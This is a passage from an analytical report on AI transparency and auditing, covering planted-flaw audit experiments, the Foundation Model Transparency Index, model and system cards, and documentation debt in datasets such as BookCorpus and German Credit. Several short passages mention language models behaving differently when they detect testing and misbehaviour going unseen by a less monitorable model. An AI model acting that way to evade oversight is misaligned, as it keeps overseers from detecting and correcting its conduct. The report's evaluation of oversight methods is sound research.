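The planted flaws also appeared fairly often in use. The rarest subgroup error affected 6% of patients, so an auditor who tried 50 patients at random would have about a 95% chance of including at least one affected patient. If a flaw appears in one conversation in a million, the auditor would need about three million conversations for the same chance, and would then have to recognise the flaw. White-box access should be most valuable for such rare flaws, because it lets the auditor direct the search instead of relying on chance.

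Flaws are also harder to recognise in a chatbot. A stroke model returns a single number, which a program can compare with the number for a slightly different patient, but there is no equally simple way to measure whether a page of legal advice is subtly misleading. Unlike a stroke model, a language model may respond differently if something in the conversation suggests it is being tested.

However, the weights of a frontier model are much harder to use. The neural networks in the stroke experiment had at most about 2,000 weights, while Mistral Large 3 has 675 billion. Casper and colleagues describe analyzing large networks thoroughly as an unsolved problem. In an auditing game that the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025, auditors could not reliably identify the altered models even with access to models' internals.

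Liu and Yang's results therefore count against a general rule that auditors need the weights, but they show little about how much the weights would help with a frontier model. They show even less about outside-the-box access, because Astra always knew what type of model it was examining, what each input meant and which patients the model was for. Liu and Yang never withheld this information, so their results don't show how much it contributed.

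### People who can see how a model works

People may get less from an explanation than a machine does, because their attention is limited. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four randomised experiments with 3,800 members of the public in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a simple formula's predictions. They all saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some saw the formula itself, which in its shortest version added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

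The formula greatly overestimated the price of an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, because it added the full amount for every bathroom, although hardly anyone would pay that much for the third. In the first experiment, people who could see the formula stayed closer to this inflated prediction than people who could not, so their own estimates were worse. This is the opposite of what one might expect, since they could see how the formula counted bathrooms. The second experiment, which used lower prices typical of the United States as a whole, gave the same result. In both experiments, the effect on how closely people followed the formula was clear only for this very odd apartment, not for one with two bathrooms.

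People who saw the two-feature version could predict its output more accurately than anyone else, but this understanding didn't help them judge when to rely on it. On ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people with a hidden eight-feature formula followed theirs, even though most participants would have done better by simply accepting the predictions.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers on the screen had distracted people from the strange apartment. In the third experiment, participants gave their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who could see the formula were no worse at correcting its mistakes than those who couldn't. In the fourth, some participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who could see the formula again did worse without the warning, but the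 difference essentially disappeared among those who saw it.

These participants were laypeople with a few minutes for each decision, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say that experts might behave differently. The researchers themselves are a small example. They chose the apartment with three bathrooms because they could see that the formula would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they note that this would have been harder to work out if the model had been hidden. The formula that helped them find this weakness hindered the participants who were trying to price apartments.

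This seems relevant to long system cards. An auditor with a particular doubt may find the evidence for it somewhere in 200 pages, but a customer who reads them without one may miss the important problem. A short warning about it would probably be more useful to the customer.

### Engineers who read about their data

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested datasheets, a form of outside-the-box information that describes where a dataset came from, what it contains and how people should use it. She gave 23 machine learning engineers an imaginary project for a chain of jewellery shops that wanted to recognise repeat thieves on camera and eventually detect suspicious behaviour. The engineers received 171 photographs of faces as a sample of the training data, which Boyd had chosen so that most showed white men. Eleven engineers, chosen at random, also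 received a datasheet. All 23 thought aloud for about 25 minutes while they planned the work.

Of the 11 engineers with a datasheet, 7 mentioned an ethical problem before Boyd asked any questions, compared with 4 of the 12 without one. The difference is encouraging but could easily be luck, because a gap at least this large in the datasheet's favour would turn up about 15% of the time if the datasheet had no effect. Only 4 of the 7 were reading the datasheet when they raised their first problem, and the other 3 were looking at the photographs or the project description.

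The datasheet also described some of the problems the engineers were meant to notice. It stated that the source of the photographs was heavily male and white, and that the people in them might not have agreed to their publication. The experiment therefore partly measured whether engineers notice a problem when a document describes it. This is still useful to know, since 10 of the 11 chose to open the document, and Boyd had worried that they wouldn't. But a developer that had overlooked the imbalance would not have mentioned it in the datasheet.

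After the planning session, Boyd asked the engineers directly whether they had noticed any ethical or legal issues. By the end of the interviews, all but one engineer had named at least one, and the exception had received a datasheet but not read it. So the engineers without a datasheet already knew enough to identify a problem when asked. The timing may have helped, because the sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when race and policing were constantly in the news.

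### Engineers who write the documentation

Explaining a system might also make its builders notice flaws. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) tested something close to this in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, with 16 people who had built and shared models. All of them first learned about model cards, and half then used a tool that displayed the sections of a model card beside their code, explained what belonged in each, and pointed out any that were empty. All 16 participants had to choose between two models, build a new one, and update an incomplete model card.

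Three of the eight people in the tool group wrote about ethics, for example by recording that the model used race and ethnicity to make its predictions. Nobody in the other group did. With such small groups, chance alone would put all three in the tool group one time in ten. One of the three is also a doubtful case, because a technical fault left that person without the tool until the end of the second task.

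Bhat and colleagues also planted three contradictions between the model card and the code without telling the participants. The tool group corrected 9 of a possible 24 contradictions, and the other group corrected 10. So the tool may have changed what people wrote about, but it did not make them better at spotting mistakes. The participants had only about 20 minutes for each task and were still learning to use the tool, so a team that used it for months might do better.

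It is also unclear whether writing about race made anyone reconsider using it in the model. Bhat and colleagues compared how people worked and the documents they produced, not the safety or fairness of the models. Writing "this model uses race" makes the model easier to understand, but the model may still treat people exactly as before.

### Planted flaws and real repairs

Researchers plant flaws so that they know the right answers when they score an auditor. They can also use the score to estimate how many natural flaws the auditor missed, but only if natural flaws are as easy to find as planted ones. On that assumption, an auditor that finds 23 of 24 planted flaws and also reports 10 natural ones probably missed less than one natural flaw. Liu and Yang's planted flaws were large and belonged to three types that the instructions had described, and the one that Astra missed was small. A natural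 flaw may be smaller still, or of a type that nobody has thought to describe.

The stroke models probably had natural flaws as well as planted ones. Many of the small irregularities that Astra reported came from ordinary training, and the scoring rules counted them as failed reports because they were small. Some may be harmless, and others may give certain patients a misleading prognosis. Telling them apart would require medical judgement and data on those patients' outcomes. An auditor of a real system has to make this distinction, which experiments with planted flaws avoid.

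Nobody in these experiments repaired a system in use and then measured whether it did less harm. Liu and Yang's earlier study came closest because it also asked Astra to edit a biased network so that the network treated the affected group correctly. A conventional script did as well as the best AI repair. Astra could find the bias without the weights but needed them to make the edit. An outside auditor with only black-box access cannot repair a model and has to persuade the developer to do it. An auditor with white-box access may also be able to tell the developer which parts to fix.

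A developer who accepts that there is a problem may still choose a bad remedy. Four of Boyd's engineers, all of whom had read the datasheet, considered replacing the unbalanced photographs with a different dataset. Two engineers, including one of those four, wanted the photographs to match the population of the United States. One engineer noticed that the photographs contained too few people with dark skin and began looking for a way to darken the white faces automatically.

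## Surveys of system cards, model cards and company disclosure

The auditors and engineers in those experiments worked with material that researchers had prepared, but anyone judging a real system has to start from what its developer publishes. Several research groups have measured how much developers publish, usually by listing things a developer could disclose and checking which ones it discloses.

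### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best-known of these lists is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies that make large general-purpose models. A team from Stanford and other universities published the first edition in October 2023. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), came out in December 2025 and appears to be the latest.

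The Index consists of 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, each worth one point. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power. Thirty cover the model itself, including its tests and release, and 36 cover how people use it and how the company handles misuse.

One indicator is whether the developer discloses how much data it used. Another is whether it provides the code and prompts an outsider would need to repeat its tests of the model's risks. A third is whether it has measured and published the overlap between its training data and the questions it uses to test the model's abilities. Outsiders lack this overlap information about Mistral Large 3, and no company earned the third point in 2025. All 13 companies earned the much easier points for publishing a change log and terms of use.

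Each indicator comes with notes on what counts as an answer and an example of a good one. A company can sometimes earn the point by saying it doesn't have the information and naming whoever does, such as the cloud provider whose machines it rents.

For the 2025 edition, the researchers asked 23 companies to report on all 100 indicators, and 7 did. The researchers compiled reports on 6 others from public documents, with some help from an AI agent. Two researchers then independently scored every answer. They agreed on 89% of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion.

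Companies could respond to their draft scores by correcting mistakes or disclosing more. On average they clarified or changed their answers on about 19 indicators, and the final scores were nearly 10 points higher than the drafts. So a score partly measures how much effort a company puts into dealing with the researchers. The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, compared with 25 for the other six. Wan and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the unpublished information that companies could include in their own reports, though companies that decline to take part may also be more secretive.

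The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and the image-model company Midjourney scored 14 each. Between 2024 and 2025, Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral AI's from 55 to 18.

### Whether companies became less open in 2025

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports a drop in score from 58 to 40, but the two scores are not directly comparable. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same. The researchers wrote 55 new ones and made the other 36 by changing, splitting or merging old ones. They also made several indicators stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point with a vague description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. A company that gave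 identical answers in both years could therefore lose points.

The set of companies also changed. Four newcomers averaged about 22, and the five companies that dropped out had averaged more than 60 the year before. Among the nine companies in both editions, the average fell only about 6 points, from roughly 55 to 49. Seven scored lower, but IBM gained 31 points and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, gained 16.

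According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of companies agreeing to submit reports also fell, from 74% to 30%. Mistral AI wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, and the researchers scored a model with published weights in 2024 and one without them in 2025. These changes and the new indicators probably all contributed to the 37-point fall in Mistral's score.

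Even so, some companies withdrew information. The Israeli developer AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming Microsoft as the provider of its computing power. Meta released its Llama 4 model without a technical report. Wan and colleagues give these as examples, not a full count, so it is hard to say how much of the 6-point fall these cases explain.

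### What the scores show about safety information

For an outsider judging safety, which indicators a company satisfies matters more than its total score. The table shows the percentage of indicators that each of four companies satisfied on five topics, according to Wan and colleagues.

| Topic (number of indicators) | Anthropic | Google | IBM | OpenAI | Average of all 13 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
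| How the company acquired its data (12) | 25% | 33% | 100% | 8% | 31% |
| What the data contains (5) | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 15% |
| Computing power (9) | 0% | 11% | 100% | 0% | 26% |
| Risks (5) | 60% | 20% | 100% | 60% | 32% |
| Safeguards added to the model (5) | 80% | 40% | 80% | 80% | 37% |

The scores are for the companies' main models of spring 2025, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, so they are dated. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed a fair amount about risks and safeguards but almost nothing about training. Anthropic's more recent system cards show the same pattern.

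Companies also disclosed more about their models' abilities than about their risks. Twelve of the 13 published tests of their model's abilities, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested its risks before release and published the results at the time. Eight companies listed the safeguards they had added in training, and three published evidence of how well these worked. Only IBM released what an outsider would need to repeat its risk tests.

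Companies that published their models' weights did not necessarily disclose much else. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all published weights and averaged about 30 points. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (August 2026) compared 16 prominent open releases with the standard definition of open-source AI, and none included the description of training data that the definition requires.

### Model cards on Hugging Face

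Hugging Face is a website where developers share models, usually with a model card attached. The 2024 analysis of 32,000 of these cards showed that researchers could study documentation on a large scale. In *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), Mamirov, Azmain and Wang followed its approach with 100 cards, but graded each topic as detailed, mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, performance measures and computing requirements. About 65% covered safety evaluation, often superficially.

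The cards also labelled their sections inconsistently. Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 different section names, and information about how to use the model appeared under 97 of them. A regulator who wanted to collect every developer's statement of intended use would have to read the cards one by one or build a tool that recognised all the different names.

Mamirov and colleagues then automated the grading with a program that searched for public documents about 50 models, had three language models grade each topic, and took the majority verdict, all for less than $3. They gave safety tests and serious risks 45% of the total weight. Information about deceptive behaviour was worth 4 points per model, or 200 across all 50, and the models lost 148 of those points.

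In a larger survey, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) investigated why some cards contain more safety information than others. They took the 500 most-downloaded models with published weights on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a model card, and 75% had some safety content. The researchers measured this content by searching the cards for words connected with risks, such as information security and harmful bias, in a framework from the American standards agency NIST.

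The amount of safety content depended mostly on the developer. Cards from Meta and Google had a lot of it, and cards for Alibaba's Qwen models had little. A model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation. *ES-Trace* (2026) found a similar pattern for a different subject, the ethics of how developers obtain their data and labour. It scored the cards of 26 models that can write code on 20 such topics. The average score was 1.77 out of 5, more than half of the individual scores were zero, and the main differences were between families of models.

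Counting words is a crude method because a card can contain the right words but little information. Chae and colleagues report that safety sections often consist of a general warning, such as "may generate harmful content", without saying what the developer tested or how the model failed. Their sample also contains only popular models, so it cannot show whether obscure ones are worse. Still, there was no sign among the 500 that users preferred models with good safety information, and a strong preference would probably have shown up. This is compatible with the 2024 study's finding that model cards had a moderate effect on downloads, since users may want a card for its instructions and skip the part on safety.

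### Reading one system card

Surveys of this size reduce each document to a few numbers. A closer look at Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives a better idea of what an outside expert can learn.

The most useful fact about the design is that Fable and its counterpart are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone, with extra safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. An expert can infer that the model still has the dangerous abilities and that Fable's safety in these fields depends on the safeguards working. A reviewer therefore knows where to look for weaknesses. Knowing the model's size and architecture would probably help less with this.

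The card's short account of the training data is much less useful. An expert can't use it to trace an odd behaviour back to the material that may have caused it.

An expert can learn from the safety tests which dangers Anthropic looked for and how the model scored. But in 2025 Anthropic had not published the code and prompts for its risk tests on Claude 4, and without them an outsider can't repeat the tests and has to trust the company's account or design new ones. Independent results can partly make up for this. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the card for the following version and devotes a section to the card's report by METR on the model's capabilities.

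Anthropic's full safety argument is in its August *Risk Report* (2026), which divides the case that its models will not cause a catastrophe through misalignment into eight numbered claims. One is that the misalignment Anthropic knows about will probably do little harm. Another, supported by four smaller claims, is that severe misalignment it has failed to notice is very unlikely. The report also lists ways the argument could be wrong, for example if models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. This structure lets a critic pick out the weakest claim and attack it. Someone who reads only the system card will miss most of the argument. The card for version 5.2 may be even harder to understand alone, because Mowshowitz describes its section on alignment risk as a "delta", meaning an update to an earlier assessment.

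System cards also tend to include little about what happens before release. Companies increasingly use their most capable models internally to automate AI research. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) found little guidance on what companies should reveal about this use, and proposed that they disclose the models' capabilities, how staff use them, the safeguards, and who oversees the work. Anthropic's risk reports cover some internal models, but a company that publishes only a card at each release could use a model internally for months before outsiders learned anything about it.

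### Why cards from different laboratories are hard to compare

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at about the same time as Anthropic released Fable 5.1, but the companies' documents do not show which model is less likely to misbehave. OpenAI ran a simulation with more than 54,000 of its own internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic gives an overall judgement that the risk is "low". OpenAI's result compares Astra only with Sol, so it cannot be converted into a rating like Anthropic's.

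Even the comparison between OpenAI's own models is difficult to interpret, because OpenAI also reports that Astra is less monitorable than Sol, meaning that misbehaviour is harder to detect by watching the model. If the flags in the simulation came from similar monitoring, some of the apparent improvement could be due to misbehaviour that the monitor missed. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing the result that raises this doubt, since it would have looked better if it had published only the first.

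A document's name does not reliably show what it contains. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares what different companies publish. OpenAI and Anthropic use "system card" for a long report on a new model, while Meta has used it for 22 explanations of AI systems behind Facebook and Instagram, such as the ones that rank posts. Google prefers "model card", and Microsoft publishes "Transparency Notes". *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that people often call a system card a model card and that the contents of the two overlap in practice.

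In *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) tried to condense 22 model and system cards into something the size of a Pokémon card. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words. Some reported dozens of numerical tests and others only a handful. Companies often invented their own tests, sometimes because the existing ones had become too easy. When two companies reported the same test, they might have run different versions of it or given their models different tools.

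In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the results, the source left out at least one basic setting that an outsider would need to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairings of model and test, only one organisation had reported a result, so there was no other result to check it against. Where several organisations had reported, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time. A lead of a few points in one company's system card could therefore easily come from how the company ran the test.

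Common measures would make laboratories easier to compare, but developers are adopting them slowly. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) examined what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI disclose about monitoring their models' written reasoning. OpenAI was the first developer to report, in a standard release document, how much this monitoring helps. Readers can compare laboratories on this measure only if the others also publish it and calculate it the same way.

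The surveys are as hard to compare as the cards. In the Transparency Index, xAI came joint last with 14 points out of 100. In a study from the same year, Mamirov and colleagues put xAI among the best companies, at about 80%. Campsie and colleagues, writing in September 2026, say that no Grok model (xAI's main line) had come with extensive documentation before the recent Grok 4.6. The studies looked at different versions of Grok and used very different criteria. The Index gives 34 points for data, computing power and other inputs, on which xAI disclosed almost nothing, while Mamirov and colleagues put most weight on safety topics. Their language-model graders may also have been more generous than human ones.

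### From a disclosure score to a safer system

A disclosure score counts statements, so a company earns the same point for good news as for bad. IBM satisfied the indicator on risk tests by reporting seven scores for problems such as deception and violence, all between 0.81 and 0.87, where higher is better. It would have earned the same point with scores of 0.2. Anthropic also earned the same point for its Claude 4 risk tests, although its system cards are the longest in Campsie and colleagues' collection.

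These statements may also be false. The Index is based on what companies publish or submit, without independent access to their records. IBM, for example, gets a point for disclosing its estimate that it spent $10 million on one of its models, but an outsider would need to see its accounts to check the figure.

A point on the Index also doesn't mean that anyone understood the statement. The AI Accountability Lab scores training-data summaries separately for comprehension, but the Index has no such score. Campsie and colleagues observe that Mowshowitz's reviews of system cards are often as long as books, because reconstructing the evidence and its caveats takes so much work. If an expert needs that much space to explain a card, most of its readers probably learn very little from it.

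Understanding a weakness does not remove it. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026), which deals with child sexual abuse material, suggests that documenting child-safety measures gives developers a natural moment to check them. But it argues that such disclosure works only if developers are required to have the measures in place before releasing a model, and currently they are not. A card disclosing that a model has no safeguards might even help offenders choose which model to use.

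One defence of the Index is that some of its indicators require action. A company must run a public bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report flaws, to honestly earn the point for having one. A company that wanted a higher score might adopt a useful practice. But it could also gain nine points by disclosing its computing power, energy use and related figures, nearly as many as the ten available for risks and for safeguards in the model. Publishing those figures would do little to prevent harm.

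There is much better evidence that the Index changes disclosure. Scores rose while the researchers were corresponding with companies, and Wan and colleagues report that some companies revealed for the first time how they protect their models' weights from theft. The Index does not measure whether any company improved its protection as a result.

None of these surveys links disclosure scores to incidents or fixes. Such a study would be difficult to do well because the Index covers only 13 companies, and their models differ enormously in ability and number of users. Companies also earn points on two of the indicators for disclosing security incidents and misuse, so a company with a high score might appear to have more incidents simply because it reports them. Comparing each company with itself over time would remove some of these problems, but changes to the indicators make that hard too.

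In June 2026, the first version of the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 described a new safeguard that limited the model's effectiveness on requests to help build advanced language models. Anthropic said that users would not be able to see when this happened. Two days later, it issued a corrected card. The safeguard now handed such requests to one of the company's Opus models, and Anthropic said that it no longer differed in nature from Fable's other safeguards. The timing suggests that readers' reactions may have prompted the change, but Anthropic could have been planning it anyway. The new arrangement is clearly more honest towards users, but it is less clear that it made the model safer. The safeguard was meant to slow down other people's AI development, and users may find a restriction easier to work around when they can see it.

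## Studies of documentation debt in datasets and models

A company can only disclose what somebody wrote down or still remembers. If a system card leaves out where the training data came from, the company may be withholding the information, or it may have no proper record to publish. The lack of a proper record is called documentation debt, and it becomes a bigger problem as people build on the same data and models.

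### How the debt grows

The term "documentation debt" comes from "technical debt" in software engineering, which is the extra work programmers leave themselves when they put speed ahead of quality. Others had already applied the idea to undocumented code. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) extended it to language models' training text. By the paper's definition, developers incur documentation debt when their datasets are both undocumented and too large to document afterwards.

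A training dataset can be too large for anyone to read. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its main language model of 2020, on 570 gigabytes of text, which is very roughly 95 billion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 3,000 years to read it all. Software can search and count the words far more quickly, but it can't determine why someone left a document out.

The choices behind earlier models also affect later ones. For GPT-2, OpenAI collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to. In a 2016 survey, 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. For GPT-3, OpenAI drew on much more of the web, but filtered the pages with a program trained to pick out text resembling GPT-2's data, Wikipedia or books, so the tastes of Reddit users influenced that model too. Bender and colleagues note that the filter reportedly removed unintelligible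 pages, but that nobody measured what else it removed.

More is known about the filter behind another dataset, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, because its makers used a public list. They discarded every page that contained any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them related to sex. One of the words was "twink", so the filter would have removed some pages written by and for gay men. Noticing this didn't repair any model, but it showed later developers what to change if they wanted to keep those pages.

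Reconstructing a model's design gets harder as unrecorded choices accumulate. Suppose each generation of a model adds three. After five generations, an engineer who wants to explain an odd behaviour has 15 choices to consider, and 105 pairs that might have caused it together. By then, some of the people who made the early choices will have left the company.

Bender and colleagues recommend that developers budget for documentation from the start and collect only as much data as they can document thoroughly. This would prevent documentation debt, but it would rule out datasets as large as today's leading models require, unless the standard of documentation were fairly low. More modestly, developers could record each choice when they make it, which takes little work compared with reconstructing it years later.

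### BookCorpus

Researchers at the University of Toronto and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compiled BookCorpus before December 2015 from free books on Smashwords, a website for self-published authors. They wanted to train a system that matched film scenes with passages in books. Other researchers then used the collection to help train more than 30 language models, including Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT. The published description of BookCorpus consisted of one paragraph and six summary statistics.

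Several years later, Bandy and Vincent (2021), in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, wrote the datasheet that BookCorpus had never had. The collection was no longer officially available, but they obtained the files through a security hole in the original researchers' website (which they reported). The files did not match the description very well:

| | Original description | What the files contained |
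|---|---|---|
| Number of books | 11,038 | 7,185 different books |
| Length of each book | More than 20,000 words | 655 files below 20,000 words; 98 empty files |
| Total length | 984.8 million words | 984.8 million in the combined text, but only 811.6 million in the separate book files |

About 35% of the supposed books were extra copies, apparently because Smashwords lists some books under several genres. Six books appeared five times each, so a model would be trained on them five times as often as on most others unless a developer removed the copies. Bandy and Vincent could not fully explain the 173 million missing words.

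They also found copyright notices that should have kept many books out of the collection. One sentence forbidding redistribution, even for non-commercial purposes, appeared 111 times. Some books contained pornographic dialogue or their authors' email addresses. The original description disclosed that romance was the largest genre, with 2,865 books, but a developer might not have guessed from this how explicit some were.

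Most of these problems were easy to find. Bandy and Vincent identified the duplicates by comparing file names, then confirmed nearly all of them with a standard file-comparison program. Anyone who had the collection could have done the same before training a model on it. The poor record seems to have mattered because it looked adequate. People repeated the figure of 11,038 books and had no obvious reason to check it.

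Bandy and Vincent had to answer "unknown" to the datasheet questions about who collected the data for BookCorpus, when they collected it, and whether they kept the raw files. They also couldn't be certain that their copy was the version used for BERT. So an outsider can document the contents of an old dataset quite well if the files survive, but has to ask the people who made it about its history.

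The study shows that the record was wrong and that authors' work was used against their stated terms, which harmed those authors. It doesn't show that the duplicates or the explicit passages made any particular model behave badly. To find out, somebody would have to train one model on the original collection and another on a cleaned version, then compare them.

### German Credit

Unlike BookCorpus, whose users lacked information, the German Credit dataset had documentation that misled its users. The dataset describes people who took out loans from a bank in southern Germany between 1973 and 1975, and whether they repaid on time. Researchers use it to test methods for making automated decisions fairer. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, surveyed the data used in more than 500 articles on fairness and found German Credit in 35, making it the third most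 popular of over 200 datasets.

The version of the German Credit dataset that most researchers use dates from 1994 and came with an incorrect table of codes. The table reversed the codes for foreign and German workers, so fewer than 5% of the borrowers appeared to be German. This mistake rarely affects numerical results, because a program processes the two codes the same way whatever they stand for.

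The mistake about sex is more serious. The dataset combines sex and marital status in a single variable, and one of its codes covers both single men and women who were married, separated or divorced. The old documentation stated that each code applied to only one sex. A typical fairness experiment trains a model to predict who will repay, compares its decisions for men and women, and adjusts it to reduce the difference. A researcher who trusted the old documentation would have put some men and women in the same group, and might then have reported that the model was fairer after closing a gap between groups that did not correctly separate men from women.

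The statistician Ulrike Grömping published a correction to German Credit in 2019, and a repaired dataset appeared as South German Credit. Fabris and colleagues list eight papers from 2020 and 2021 that still treated sex as if it could be read from the old version. The new name may be one reason people missed the correction. Fabris and colleagues distinguish between "opacity", when the information about a dataset is poor, and "sparsity", when good information exists but doesn't reach the people who need it. The problem with German Credit was opacity until 2019 and has been sparsity since.

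Scattered documentation may be a more common problem in this field than missing documentation. Fabris and colleagues wrote short descriptions of 226 datasets and rarely had to drop one for lack of information. But they had to search papers and websites, and 79 curators and other experts helped them check the results. This suggests that researchers can still clear much of the documentation debt on public datasets while the people who made them can answer questions.

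Damage is better established for German Credit than for BookCorpus, but it is damage to research. Fabris and colleagues say that experiments that purportedly extract borrowers' sex from German Credit are "noisy at best". Choosing a fairness method based on such an experiment might lead a bank to treat its customers worse, but the survey contains no example of this.

### What practitioners say about their own records

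Interviews give a better idea of how poor records arise inside companies. In *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems*, Nahar, Zhou and colleagues (2021) report interviews with 45 practitioners from 28 organisations. The documentation that came with data was "almost never sufficient" for model builders to understand the data. One participant described databases where other teams had dumped features, sometimes 10,000 to a row. Others had found that the meaning or format of their data changed without notice.

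Several interviewees said they had built models that did well on the data they received but badly in use, partly because nobody had told them clearly what the real data would look like. These failures are closer to a safety problem than anything in the BookCorpus study, because a model that fails on unfamiliar data can do harm. But the interviewees also blamed poor data in general, so better documentation might not have prevented the failures.

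Small gaps in the records become permanent when staff leave. At one of the organisations, two people said they had lost knowledge, and even a model, when colleagues left. Chang and Custis (2022), in *Understanding Implementation Challenges in Machine Learning Documentation*, heard similar accounts among 24 practitioners. One said a model's documentation was hard to update because the model had changed many times within a few months and its owner had then left. Large technology companies had particular trouble documenting their older models, because the people who had built them had moved to other teams or employers.

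The people who could prevent documentation debt have little reason to do so, since documentation mostly helps somebody else. Heger and colleagues (2022) asked 14 practitioners at a large technology company to fill in a 51-question datasheet about data they had worked with. One said, "My job is to ship stuff. Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork." Several preferred to rely on the code that had produced the data, partly because they feared a separate document would go out of date. Code shows what somebody did to the data but is usually a poor record of why they did it or what they tried first.

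Another team at the company had already wasted work because it had no record of where some data came from. Somebody had developed a model with the data, which a team member described as very useful in itself but useless without documentation. The team then began keeping its own simple datasheets. Refusing to rely on data of unknown origin was arguably the safe decision.

More documentation is not always better. Chang and Custis's interviewees worried about producing a "wall of documentation" that nobody would read, and one of Heger and colleagues' participants said most people glanced at the team's wiki and then asked for a meeting anyway. Teams also discard many experimental models, so most of the effort of fully documenting each one would be wasted.

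These interviews are a few years old, and practice has improved. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of practitioners published up to August 2025. Many studies from 2018 to 2022 found that teams kept no records of issues such as fairness and potential harm. More recent studies found that documentation was more standardised and that a few employers considered it when judging staff performance. Practitioners still struggled to keep documents current while models changed quickly, and some feared that the work was becoming a formality. Published cards show signs of this. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2024), in *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models*, found that many projects had identical text about ethics.

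Only 2 of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed included controlled experiments, while 106 used interviews. Interviews are a good way to learn that records are missing and what problems people blame on their absence, but they can't show how often better records would have prevented those problems. The participants also don't represent the companies that build the largest models. Nahar and colleagues deliberately recruited most of theirs outside big technology companies, and Chang and Custis chose people who already worked on documentation.

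### Frontier models and records that go out of date

Documentation is probably harder to keep up to date at the leading AI companies, because they release models so often. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*). At that pace, a company that published a risk report every three to six months, as Anthropic does, would release roughly 7 to 15 models between reports. System cards only partly fill the gap, because they may rely on the last risk report for the wider safety argument.

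A risk report is also slightly out of date on the day it appears. Anthropic published its second one on 14 August 2026, but it covers events only up to 15 July, before Claude Opus 5 came out. Mowshowitz comments in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. The wait for the next report matters more. If reports come out every three to six months with a one-month delay, the newest information in each will be four to seven months old when the next one replaces it.

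Developers can also change a safeguard without releasing a new model, so a card that was accurate at launch can become wrong. Mamirov and colleagues write that new capabilities, further training and safety interventions "rarely trigger corresponding updates" to a model's documents, which they offer as a general observation, not a measured rate. There are exceptions, such as the revised cards for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, but both revisions came within a week of publication, when many people were reading the cards closely. They don't show whether companies update a card when they adjust a filter six months later. A dated list of changes to each model's safeguards would show this and be much shorter than a new system card.

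Training models on other models' outputs probably adds to documentation debt in a less visible way. Anthropic's recent system cards list synthetic data from other models among the training sources. Suppose a developer rewarded an older model for agreeing with users, and a newer model learns from its answers. An auditor could read all of those answers and find no record of the reward, because it was part of the older model's training. If a different company built the older model, the newer model's developer may not have the record either. This resembles how GPT-2's data shaped GPT-3, but how often it causes real problems seems to be unknown.

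### When the makers lack the record too

According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic's August report revealed that the company had an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's staff could test the model and restrict its use while the public was unaware of it, but outsiders could not check that work.

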